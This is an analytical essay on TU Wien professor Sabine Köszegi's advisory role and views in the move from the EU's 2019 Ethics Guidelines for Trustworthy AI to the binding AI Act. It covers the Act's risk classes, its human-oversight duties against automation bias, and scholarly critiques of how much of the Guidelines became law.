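# Sabine Köszegi on the EU AI Act and AI regulation

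## Köszegi's part in the move from voluntary guidelines to binding law

Sabine Theresia Köszegi is professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien in Vienna and has advised public bodies on artificial intelligence since 2017. In 2018 the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 advisers from universities, companies and civil society. The group published its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is binding and shares some of the Guidelines' ideas and much of their vocabulary. Köszegi therefore helped to write a forerunner of the Act. The Commission drafted the Act itself, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated and adopted it. Her public remarks on the move from guidelines to law are scattered, and the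 fullest are from 2021, when the Act was a draft.

### Her research and her posts

Köszegi came to AI policy from the study of organisations. According to TU Wien DIGHUM's short biography, *Sabine Köszegi*, she studied business administration in Vienna and Illinois and took her doctorate at the University of Vienna with a dissertation on trust in virtual organisations. She has continued to work on trust. The projects on her university profile, TU Wien's *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, include a doctoral college on trust in robots, a Mercedes-Benz-funded study of trust in automated personal assistants, and a project on robots in care work.

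Much of this work concerns what happens to a person's job and judgement once a machine takes part in it. Köszegi's 2026 slides, *Der überflüssige Mensch* ("The Superfluous Human"), compare two arrangements. In the ideal one, the AI supports an employee, who deals with the client and keeps the power to act. In the one she finds in practice, the AI decides and the employee passes the decision on. The comparison is about offices, but it matters for any law that relies on human oversight, because someone who only relays the machine's decisions does little to oversee it.

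Köszegi's first advisory post was chair of the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. On television in October 2021, she said the government had set up the council in 2017 under the minister Jörg Leichtfried. Austria was then a front-runner in Europe, she said, and Swiss radio called her to ask what a "robot council" was supposed to do. The council published a white paper in November 2018, but the government did not present its AI strategy until August 2021. By that October, Köszegi placed Austria last in Europe. She blamed two changes of government and an interim cabinet of experts.

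Köszegi no longer holds that post or her seat on the Expert Group. TU Wien describes both roles in the past tense, so the biography that still lists her as a member of the Expert Group is out of date. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, in *policy advising*, a list of his own appointments, dates his membership of the Expert Group to 2018–2020 and of the Austrian council to 2017–2021.

Köszegi's 2026 slides list three current advisory posts: member of the federal government's AI Advisory Board, chair of the Austrian UNESCO commission's advisory board on AI ethics, and member of a pool of AI advisers to the City of Vienna. The federal board has the closest tie to the AI Act. According to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective*, its eleven members advise the government on technical, social and ethical questions. They also advise the AI Service Desk, an information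 office at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, on putting the Act into practice. The UNESCO board was appointed in July 2023 to accompany UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in Austria, according to *governance frameworks for artificial intelligence* in Rudolphina, the University of Vienna's magazine. That recommendation is not binding, so Köszegi now works on both binding and non-binding texts.

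### What the Expert Group wrote in 2019

The Commission asked the Expert Group for one paper of ethics guidelines and another of recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft of the guidelines for public comment in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019.

The group's central term was "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group said little about lawfulness because it took for granted that developers must obey existing law. It devoted the Guidelines to ethics and robustness, and to what developers should do in these areas beyond what the law already required.

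The group derived four principles from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own decisions, so the system must not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, with special attention to vulnerable people and to unequal power, such as between employer and employee. Fairness requires a just distribution of benefits and burdens, without unfair bias, and a real chance to contest a decision. Explicability requires openness about a system's purpose and capabilities and, as far as possible, an explanation of its decisions to the people they affect.

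The group acknowledged that these principles can conflict. Its example was predictive policing, which may prevent harm but intrude on people's liberty. It did not rank the principles, and left those who build and use AI to reason through each conflict and document the result.

Principles at this level don't tell an engineer what to do on Monday morning. The group therefore turned them into seven requirements:

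| Requirement | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices about the system, and a person can monitor it and step in. |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system works reliably, resists attack and has a fallback when something fails. |
| Privacy and data governance | The developer protects personal data and controls the quality of the data and access to it. |
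| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI, and someone can trace and explain its results. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, and people of different ages and abilities can use it. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers take account of effects on society, democracy and the environment. |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can get redress. |

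The group then issued a list of questions that organisations could use to check their own systems against the seven requirements. It tested the list with companies and published a revised version in 2020.

The Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, the Expert Group's second paper, advised the Commission to regulate according to risk and to consider new legal duties where AI could seriously affect people's lives. The group was therefore already pointing towards binding law two months after its voluntary guidelines. The paper also dealt with research funding. Köszegi recalled in 2021 that the members had argued at length over whether Europe should pool its money in a few large centres or strengthen its existing institutions. They settled on the decentralised model.

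Köszegi's university says she "contributed significantly" to both papers, but the group published them collectively, so it is impossible to say how much of either is hers.

### Guideline and regulation

Suppose a company develops software that screens CVs, and a bank uses it to choose whom to interview. Under the Ethics Guidelines, both may adopt or ignore the seven requirements. If they adopt them, they check their own compliance. The Guidelines contain no penalty if the software turns out to mark down women, though data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, as they did before 2019.

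The European Commission uses the same example to explain whom the AI Act binds. The developer of the CV-screening tool is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and both have duties under the Act. Such software counts as high-risk, so the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements before putting it on the market. For some systems, an independent body must assess this. The bank must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it. National market surveillance authorities can investigate, demand corrections and take a system off the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, and 35 million euros or 7 percent for forbidden practices.

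As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to write it into their own law. It also covers companies outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market. It exempts systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and research and development before a product is released.

The Act is binding, but it places requirements on fewer systems than the Guidelines covered. The Expert Group addressed the Guidelines to everyone who develops or uses AI, whatever the system. The Act sorts systems by risk, and according to the Commission, most of them carry no additional legal obligations.

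The final text of the Act came five years after the Guidelines. Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. TU Wien DIGHUM's *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation* (2021) announced an online lecture at Köszegi's own university for 8 June 2021, in which the Commission official Irina Orssich would present the proposal.

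The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024, after what GZERO Media's *How to govern the unknown* called a five-year effort, and the member states' governments approved it in May. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The bans have applied since February 2025, and other parts follow in stages.

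The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations, so nothing Köszegi said about the draft in 2021 can count as a judgement on them.

### The public record of her views

Most of the evidence for Köszegi's part comes from two public appearances in 2021, well before the Act was adopted. On 28 June 2021 she and her colleague Michael Filzmoser gave an online talk on the opportunities and risks of AI. TU Wien's summary, *AI is neither intelligent nor artificial* (2021), takes its title from a phrase of the researcher Kate Crawford. The speakers warned that AI systems create an illusion of objectivity, which leads people to trust them too much. They also discussed what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation, in which an organisation replaces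 its operators with a machine but keeps operators on to watch it and step in when it fails. They presented the Expert Group's four principles as a response grounded in human rights.

The summary lists "key learnings" but does not attribute them to individual speakers. It does not mention the AI Act, although the draft was two months old. It is decent evidence of what worried Köszegi about AI that summer, but it reveals little about her view of the Commission's proposal.

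The second appearance is much more useful. Köszegi was one of two outside experts who joined members of five parties on the 18 October 2021 edition of "Politik am Ring", the Austrian parliament's discussion programme. Parlament Österreich's *Zurück aus der Zukunft* (2021) ("Back from the Future") is a full transcript. The topic was Austria's AI strategy, but she spoke briefly and directly about the draft Act, touching on which applications it would regulate and whether Austria's authorities would have people able to assess them.

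She also favoured the European approach for partly commercial reasons. Europe has no Google or Facebook and lacks their access to data, she argued, but it is strong in fields such as automation and sensor technology. She expected that if Europe set high ethical standards that respect human rights, consumers would pay for the quality and Europe could set standards internationally. Helmut Brandstätter, a member of parliament for the liberal NEOS party, interrupted to ask whether there was a common European story, because he couldn't see one. Köszegi pointed to the draft regulation and called it a joint project that makes sense only at European level. That answers his objection as far as the rules are concerned, but she offered no evidence that evening that customers will pay more for ethical AI.

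Köszegi expected Austria to have to implement the regulation in "two, three years". In a film shown during the programme, Clemens Wasner of the association AI Austria expected mid-2023. Her estimate was closer to the date of entry into force, which came a little under three years later.

Few sources record Köszegi's views since the AI Act was adopted, and none of those found contains her assessment of the final law, though she may have given one elsewhere. In *Aber die positive Botschaft ist*, a July 2025 interview for the Austrian public employment service, she said that AI has many critical aspects and therefore needs regulation, but she did not name the AI Act or say whether she had it in mind. Most of the interview is about jobs and skills, though she also complained of "digital coercion" when search engines and websites push generative AI on users who never asked for it. *Macht Künstliche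 Intelligenz Schule?*, an undated video interview with her published by the Austrian parliament, covers AI in schools and what legal rules the digital world needs. Her 2026 slides are about work and do not mention the Act.

Her advisory boards have also published texts. The UNESCO board marked its founding on 5 July 2023, five months before the political agreement on the Act, with *Zur Dringlichkeit der Umsetzung der UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Österreichische UNESCO-Kommission, 2023), a statement on the urgency of acting on the UNESCO recommendation. After the Act entered into force, the government's AI Advisory Board and the national research council, FORWIT, jointly issued *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024). The two bodies noted that none of the leading AI companies is European and called for more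 expertise in schools, universities, companies and public offices. Köszegi had called for much the same in the 2021 broadcast, but the recommendation is a joint text of both bodies and cannot be quoted as hers.

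## Which uses of AI should be regulated

Köszegi's case for regulating AI by risk comes from a few minutes of the October 2021 broadcast, when the AI Act was still a draft. Her answers to different questions together form a fairly coherent argument.

### Her argument in 2021

Köszegi began by explaining that the term "AI" covers many kinds of technology. She said the recent excitement owed a lot to a DeepMind program's 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. But AI also includes older systems built on logical rules, and robots with mechanical parts. A law on AI therefore has to deal with products that have very little in common.

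Köszegi sorted AI applications by who they affect. According to the transcript from Parlament Österreich, she contrasted applications that are highly risky "because they affect people" with software that optimises a process in a cement works, which involves hardly anyone. The draft regulated only applications that reach into extremely sensitive areas. Everywhere else, she thought the state should invest, for instance in secure networks for sharing data.

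She also wanted the rules to apply across Europe. Lukas Gerhold of Siemens gave a practical reason for this in a film shown later in the programme. Siemens customers export machines across the EU and beyond, and if they build AI into those machines, they need uniform conditions for getting them approved and running them.

Which uses of AI should be regulated depends largely on what "affect" means. Köszegi didn't define the word, which is understandable on a discussion programme, but the lawmakers had to decide which uses the law would cover.

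### How the adopted Act sorts AI

EU lawmakers mostly used lists to define which uses of AI the Act regulates. According to the European Commission, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning what it does and how people are meant to use it. The Act as adopted in 2024 has the following classes, plus separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Class | Examples | Consequence |
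| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may market or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk systems (Article 6, Annexes I and III) | AI-based medical software; software that filters job applications | Allowed if provider and deployer meet set duties |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
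| The remainder | Most AI systems | No additional duties |
| General-purpose AI models | The models behind chatbots | Separate duties for the model's provider |

The bans are narrower than their headings suggest. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, but a member state can pass a law allowing it to find suspects in 16 types of very serious crime, to search for certain victims and missing persons, and to prevent threats to life or terrorist attacks. Police may also identify a suspect from recorded footage if a judge or an administrative authority approves. Helmut Brandstätter, the NEOS member of parliament, said in the 2021 broadcast that "we must reject" police facial recognition, but the adopted law does not ban it completely.

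A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission reviews the list every year. Under Article 6, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

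The transparency duties are lighter. In a television interview summarised by the University of Vienna, computer scientist Sebastian Schrittwieser said that a chatbot must identify itself as a chatbot at first contact, and that a note in the terms and conditions is not enough. Companies that distribute photorealistic AI images must label them visibly. The programme's example was a property advertisement showing a living room furnished by AI.

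A system can fall into two of the table's levels at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants has to tell them it is an AI and also meet the high-risk duties. The levels can overlap in this way even though the table ranks them and Clemens Wasner of AI Austria described the draft as a four-level pyramid in the 2021 broadcast.

General-purpose models don't fit the Act's risk levels, because a model that can write poems, code and dismissal letters has no single purpose to classify. The Act therefore regulates the model itself. Its provider must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models could pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone carry out a chemical attack or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more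 than 10^25 computing operations, though the Commission can exempt models above this threshold and include models below it.

### The cement works

The AI Act treats Köszegi's own example as she would have expected. Suppose a factory buys software that adjusts its kiln's fuel and temperature to save energy. This use isn't on the list of prohibited practices, Annex III has no entry for industrial efficiency, and the software doesn't interact with people. It therefore falls into the remaining category, which carries no additional duties.

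The cement works is a good example of a harmless use of AI, but other software at the same works could be high-risk. A camera system that stops the crusher when a worker reaches into it is a safety component of a machine. Under the 2024 text, it is high-risk if machinery law requires an outside assessment. Köszegi mentioned the EU's Machinery Directive alongside the draft Act in the broadcast, so she evidently saw the two as a package. Software that rates the kiln operators' performance would fall under the employment category in Annex III.

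Even a kiln program can affect people, because cement kilns produce emissions and people live near them. The Commission lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, but none of the risk classes covers a kiln program just because it makes the kiln burn more fuel than it should, so other laws have to deal with that.

### The jobseekers

The film that opened the broadcast, not Köszegi, gave the harder example. The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, wanted to calculate automatically how likely certain jobseekers were to find work. Critics said the system would discriminate against some groups. The AMS denied that it used AI. The film's narrator replied that the system would probably count as AI under the EU draft and that, as a high-risk application, it would be "prevented".

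The narrator had good grounds for the first half of that, since the 2021 draft included statistical methods in its list of AI techniques. The adopted definition is narrower. It requires an AI system to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, and it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A scoring system that learns its weights from the records of past jobseekers would probably qualify, while one whose weights officials had set by hand probably would not, even if it treated people in exactly the same way.

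If the system is AI, the next step is to check it against the ban on social scoring. The ban covers scores that lead to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. An employment office that uses someone's work history to estimate their job prospects stays within one context. If it added data about their private life, it would be much more likely to violate the ban.

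The AMS system is probably not prohibited, but it is very likely high-risk. Among the categories in Annex III, it fits better under access to essential public services and benefits than under employment, provided that the score helps to decide who gets support. The employment category mainly concerns recruitment and the management of workers, and the AMS is not hiring the people it scores. The exception for harmless systems does not apply, since estimating a person's job prospects from personal data is profiling.

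Neither the draft nor the adopted law bans high-risk systems, however, so "prevented" is the wrong word. The AMS could use such a system after the provider had shown that it met the requirements and the AMS had carried out its own duties, including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The high-risk label does make a system more expensive and easier to challenge, which may be enough to make an agency give up on it.

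By Köszegi's test, the AMS software should clearly be regulated, since its whole purpose is to judge people, though she did not discuss the case in the broadcast. According to TU Wien's summary of her June 2021 talk with Michael Filzmoser, decisions by algorithms raise the same questions of transparency, discrimination and accountability as decisions by people.

### Where her test and the law part

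Her test covers more uses of AI than the Act does. An online shop's recommendation system, which the film used as an everyday example of AI, affects millions of people but is not high-risk under the Act. Software that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face is not high-risk either. Schrittwieser noted that the labelling duties do not cover private use, such as making a joke picture of a relative, although the relative may well feel affected.

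In other places, the law covers more than a quick reading of Köszegi's test would suggest. Software that keeps an electricity grid safe may process no data about people, but it is high-risk because its failure can harm them. General-purpose models are a bigger departure from her test, because their providers have duties before anyone has decided what to use the models for, and the test can only be applied to a specific use.

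In her 2026 slides on generative AI, Köszegi adapts a scheme by Stanford researchers that compares how much workers want to hand over a task with how well AI can do it. She marks a "red zone" where AI is capable but workers do not want it, and calls this zone politically and ethically sensitive. She made a similar point in 2021, when she said she always starts by asking what technology should do and what people want machines to do for them. The Act requires employers to tell staff before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not require that staff want the system.

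In her slides, Köszegi also warns of "cognitive surrender", the researchers Shaw and Nave's term for uncritically handing one's thinking over to AI. In the experiment she cites, people with AI support rarely overruled its wrong answers, and neither rewards nor feedback removed the effect. Much of this harm would come from ordinary office use, most of which falls into the Act's residual risk category. She proposes investing in people's skills and in tools that strengthen their autonomy, but does not propose a new risk class.

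### One set of rules for Europe

Some background to Brandstätter's doubt about a common European story came earlier in the broadcast, when he cited a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee about the contest between Silicon Valley and China. Europe gets half a page in it. According to Brandstätter, Lee gave Europe no chance, partly because of weak research and partly because of data protection.

In her reply about the draft regulation, Köszegi discussed the rules. When the moderator, Gerald Groß, asked whether each country was following its own strategy, she added that member states should contribute their research centres and test facilities to the common effort. They would have to handle education themselves, because the Commission has no power over it. She then regretted that Austria's strategy hardly set any priorities. She thereby conceded much of Brandstätter's point that Europe can have a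 common law without a common plan for research and investment.

Even a common EU law leaves some room for national differences. In *AI*, FORWIT's notice announcing the 2024 joint recommendation, the research council's chairman, Thomas Henzinger, warned that national implementation could lead to very different rules. He asked for a uniform approach "without excessive restrictions".

Groß also asked Köszegi whether good researchers would leave for places with more money and fewer rules. She answered that the rules affect only sensitive uses and that Austria would have no problem, since they apply throughout Europe. That addresses the worry that researchers will move to Munich, but not that they will move to California, which is surely what people usually have in mind. The adopted Act's exemption for research is a better answer, because a university lab can do most of its work without the Act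 applying, although a start-up that wants to sell the result cannot. Money, which Groß had mentioned first, is a separate problem, and Köszegi agreed that concrete measures on infrastructure were missing.

### Do the rules pay?

Köszegi expected high ethical standards to pay off commercially. The best recent evidence on how companies see the Act comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and supported by the German AI Association. The researchers conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society.

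Companies generally supported the risk-based approach. The software group SAP said it would rather comply with one act than 27, and pointed to American states each making their own AI rules. Köszegi makes the same case for Europe-wide rules. Empion, which expects the Act to affect it because it works in recruitment, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said it had always regarded documentation as good engineering.

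The complaints were mostly about applying the Act. Companies struggled to tell whether their systems were high-risk, and several participants doubted that fixed categories can work, because harm depends so much on context. The bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with German banking rules it already follows. If that is right, the Act adds few substantive requirements for N26, but the bank may have to document the same things twice. Tiplu, a medical software company, feared that separate audits would be a heavy burden for smaller firms.

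One interviewee, Carsten Kraus, thought the Act would be a good regulation if it bound the whole world, but that regulating only in Europe would bring economic disaster. The themes Hacker and colleagues drew from the interviews include investor scepticism, longer development times and firms avoiding high-risk products. Another was compliance as a competitive advantage, which Köszegi was hoping for.

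The study's sample is small and hand-picked, so it can show what kinds of costs and benefits firms expect, but not how large they are. Interviews with firms also can't establish whether consumers will pay more, which was the core of her claim. I expect the answer to differ a lot between a hospital buying diagnostic software and someone choosing a free chatbot.

Philip Meissner, a strategy professor at ESCP Business School, is less hopeful. In *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), he argued that the Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI" and may already be holding companies back. This is an early opinion, since the high-risk duties did not yet apply in March 2026. Any effect by then came from the parts already in force and from companies preparing for the rest.

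The hope of setting international standards depends on the EU standing by its own rules. One civil society group in the Bertelsmann study called the Act a global model that other jurisdictions look to. But Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe had already warned, in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), that the EU's turn towards deregulation put its credibility as a norm-setter at risk. She called for more investment and for Europe's own digital infrastructure, much as Köszegi had in 2021. Six months after her warning, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI*, 2025), citing the need to strengthen competitiveness and lighten the regulatory burden.

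## How much of the Ethics Guidelines became law

The Ethics Guidelines appear in Recital 27 of the AI Act, part of a preamble that explains the law but creates no duties. The recital lists the Expert Group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. Developers should apply them where possible, and anyone drafting a voluntary code of conduct should start from them. The Guidelines therefore remain voluntary, as they were in 2019, but lawmakers made parts of their content binding by writing similar duties into the Act's articles.

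### The seven requirements in the Act

The table uses the 2024 text of the Act. Unless it says otherwise, the duties apply only to high-risk systems.

| Requirement | Where the Act takes it up | Whom it binds | What stayed voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26; Article 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | Provider and deployer; Article 27 binds only some deployers | Impact assessments by most private companies |
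| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Provider | Nothing substantial |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10; data protection law covers privacy | Provider | Nothing substantial |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13; Article 86 (right to an explanation); Article 50, whatever the risk class | Provider and deployer | Software that explains its own results |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (bias); Article 16 (accessibility) | Provider | Diverse development teams; consulting the people affected |
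| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty; providers of general-purpose models document energy use | Providers of those models | Almost all of it |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17; Article 85 (complaints to an authority) | Provider, for records and quality management | Explaining trade-offs between the requirements |

Under Article 9, the provider of the CV-screening tool has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the tool and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 10 requires suitable and representative data and a check for bias. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, tell the bank what the tool can and cannot do, and keep it accurate and secure.

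The check for bias is one of the more useful duties. In *Automated/Algorithmic Decision Systems*, her slides for a summer school in Vienna, Köszegi (2022) cited an analysis of 133 AI systems, about half of which had a gender bias. She listed recruiting software among the systems that employers buy in the hope of fairer decisions.

Societal and environmental well-being is the requirement in the guidelines that the Act covers least. Article 9 does not list harm to the climate or to public debate among the risks a provider must manage. An expert quoted in Rudolphina's *AI Policies* said the Act protects too little against dangers including the impact on the climate.

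The biggest loss is in scope. The Guidelines were meant for all AI, but Articles 9 to 15 bind only the providers of high-risk systems. For other systems, Article 95 tells the Commission and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can draw on the Guidelines and cover environmental impact, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. Article 4 is an exception because it requires providers and deployers to make sure their staff know enough about AI, whatever the risk class, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace this duty with encouragement.

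The Act also narrowed the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Guidelines recommended one wherever a system might harm such rights, but Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. A private bank therefore must assess the software that scores its borrowers but not the software that screens its job applicants, although both are high-risk.

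The Expert Group had asked for the law to go further. The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung write in *The European Union's AI Act* that the group's June 2019 recommendations called for the Guidelines to be mandatory for the public sector. For private companies, the group asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments, consultation with the people affected, and effective redress. The Act imposes none of these requirements generally. A public office that uses AI outside the high-risk list may ignore most of the Guidelines.

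However, the adopted law is stronger than the draft Köszegi discussed in 2021. Smuha and Yeung point out that the draft gave no rights to people assessed using AI systems. During the negotiations, the European Parliament pressed for remedies and for the impact assessment. It also introduced the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's guidance extends to job candidates. In 2022 Köszegi still listed software that reads applicants' emotions from video among the tools recruiters use.

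### Human oversight and the ironies of automation

Human oversight is the closest of the seven requirements to Köszegi's research. It is hard to achieve because people trust AI too much and because of the ironies of automation, two problems from her June 2021 talk with Michael Filzmoser. According to TU Wien's summary of the talk, AI also turns the person who used to decide into a mediator between the client and the system.

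Köszegi's 2022 slides list three of the ironies of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in a 1983 paper. Engineers automate the tasks that are easy to automate, which may not be the ones people want to give up. Managers expect operators to take over in a crisis, but people lose skills they no longer use. Operators also have to supervise a machine that their employer bought because it supposedly does the job better than they do.

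For a 2016 study, Wihlborg and colleagues interviewed staff at a Swedish government agency that used software to assess whether applicants qualified for benefits. The officials remained formally responsible for every decision. Yet they saw themselves as people who kept the system running, and they thought a proposal based on all the available information left no room for doubt.

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this problem by name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,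 and to support them.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight measures to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A provider therefore has some choice among three models in Köszegi's slides, which differ in how closely people follow the system's work. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene during design and then monitors the system's operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it.

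She also says in her slides that human oversight requires explainable AI, meaning software whose results people can understand. Article 13 of the Act requires only that a system be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. Good instructions may achieve this without an explanation of each result.

### What Article 14 cannot secure

Being aware of automation bias does not eliminate it. In the "cognitive surrender" experiment from Köszegi's 2026 slides, even rewards and feedback did not help, and time pressure made people perform worse.

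The provider can't control how much time the bank gives its recruiters to check applications. Suppose one recruiter has to check 400 in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, enough to read the score and glance at the CV. She has done the training, may override any score, and knows what automation bias is, so the bank could plausibly argue that it has complied. A regulator might answer that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

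The law also does little to prevent the loss of skills. The Expert Group's voluntary checklist asked organisations whether their system might de-skill the workforce and what they had done to prevent it. The Act does not require organisations to consider or prevent de-skilling. It does require the recruiter to be competent, and a conscientious bank might choose to have her assess some applications unaided to keep her judgement in practice.

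Employers also still choose what to automate. The legal scholar Tatiana Cutts argued in 2022 that human judgement on individual cases is not enough, because someone first has to decide whether an organisation should use the system at all. Köszegi took up this argument in 2023 and said that management should make that decision and carry overall accountability. Article 27 requires some deployers to consider the question before they start using a system. Most private employers have no such duty, though they must inform their staff.

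Jeremias Adams-Prassl, who studies how employment law can adapt to management by algorithm, also doubts that human oversight is enough. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he said that a human in the loop is perhaps a good start but "often it won't work". He argued that it does not necessarily protect people from bias or error, and that the law has to look at the broader system.

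Koeszegi (as she spells her name in English), Zafari and Grabler (2024) argue in *The computer says no* that handing decisions to automated systems can diffuse accountability and reduce workers' autonomy and their belief in their own abilities. The Act puts its duties on companies, so a recruiter who uses hiring software does not personally face its fines, but her employer could still blame her for a bad hire that the software recommended.

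Still, Article 14 is worth having. In her 2026 slides, Köszegi links greater knowledge of AI to less automation bias, and more confidence in one's own abilities to more critical thinking. This supports the training duty, if the training covers the job as well as the software. The design of the system can also help. Langer and colleagues found in 2021 that people felt more capable and more satisfied with their decision when the system gave its advice only after they had worked through the information themselves. A provider could make the CV tool hide its score until the recruiter has made her own assessment. The Act permits this design but doesn't require it, and a harmonised standard could recommend it.

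### The dispute over fundamental rights

Two people who worked on the Guidelines have criticised how they were carried over into the Act: Yeung, a member of the Expert Group, and Smuha, its coordinator until July 2019. They accept that the high-risk duties resemble the group's requirements. But most of these duties, they argue, concern technical performance, and a system can work reliably, consistently and as its provider claims while still violating someone's rights.

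The provider's own judgement is central to Smuha and Yeung's case. Under Article 9, the company that wants to sell a system decides which remaining risks are "acceptable", and they note that the people who bear those risks might decide very differently. The University of Graz's *Gewinn und Gefahr* reports a representative survey in which Austrians' perception of AI risks differed, in part considerably, from the assessment in the Act. This is some evidence that such views diverge, though it concerns lawmakers rather than companies.

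They also find a possible gap in the wording of Article 9, which limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through information for the deployer. This could be read to mean that a provider may ignore a risk it can't reduce. It could also mean that a system must stay off the market if such a risk is unacceptable, which fits the Act's purpose better. They doubt that the impact assessment will achieve much, because the Act promises deployers an automated tool to simplify it, which invites box-ticking.

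Most providers of systems on the Annex III list also assess their own compliance. Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan, who found that toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Recall numbers also depend on how thoroughly authorities look for defects. But the comparison may understate the risks of self-assessment for AI, because bias in a system's scores is harder to detect than a physical defect such as a loose button.

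The best reply to Smuha and Yeung, who find the Act's technical duties beside the point, is that these duties help people enforce the laws that already protect fundamental rights. The European Commission argues that this protection is strong but that opaque AI can make it hard to apply, and that the Act's records will give authorities the information they need to investigate. For example, discrimination law already forbids the bank to reject a woman because of her sex, but a woman rejected by the CV tool has little chance of proving discrimination if nobody knows how the tool reached its score. Under the Act there should be logs, documentation of the training data and a record of the bias checks, which would be evidence for her claim.

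Under Article 86, she can also ask the bank to explain the tool's role in its decision. This right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and other laws can make exceptions to it.

This reply works well against the complaint that the duties are merely technical. It is less convincing on acceptable risk, because records help after the harm has happened, while Article 9 is supposed to prevent it. It also assumes that people can navigate several laws. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, concluded that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity. Rejected applicants, unlike large banks, usually can't hire lawyers to deal with that.

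### Köszegi's own judgement

No source found gives Köszegi's view of how much of the Guidelines the adopted Act preserved. Her closest statements date from the negotiations. In September 2022, she answered the question "What needs to be done?" with a slide on the requirements for trusted AI, followed by one on regulation with examples such as social scoring, recruiting and chatbots, so she evidently saw the two as parts of one answer. In 2023 she described the Expert Group's framework as the foundation of the regulation then under negotiation, but that doesn't show whether she was satisfied with the regulation.

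Her work from that period shows what she would probably look for. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, slides for the Austrian trade union GPA, Koeszegi (2023) presented the future of work with AI as a choice between empowerment and disempowerment. The same year, she wrote that assessment tools can empower people if they cover the whole working environment as well as the user's screen. She noted that the Expert Group's checklist did this through the requirement of societal and environmental well-being. That is the requirement the Act left almost entirely voluntary.

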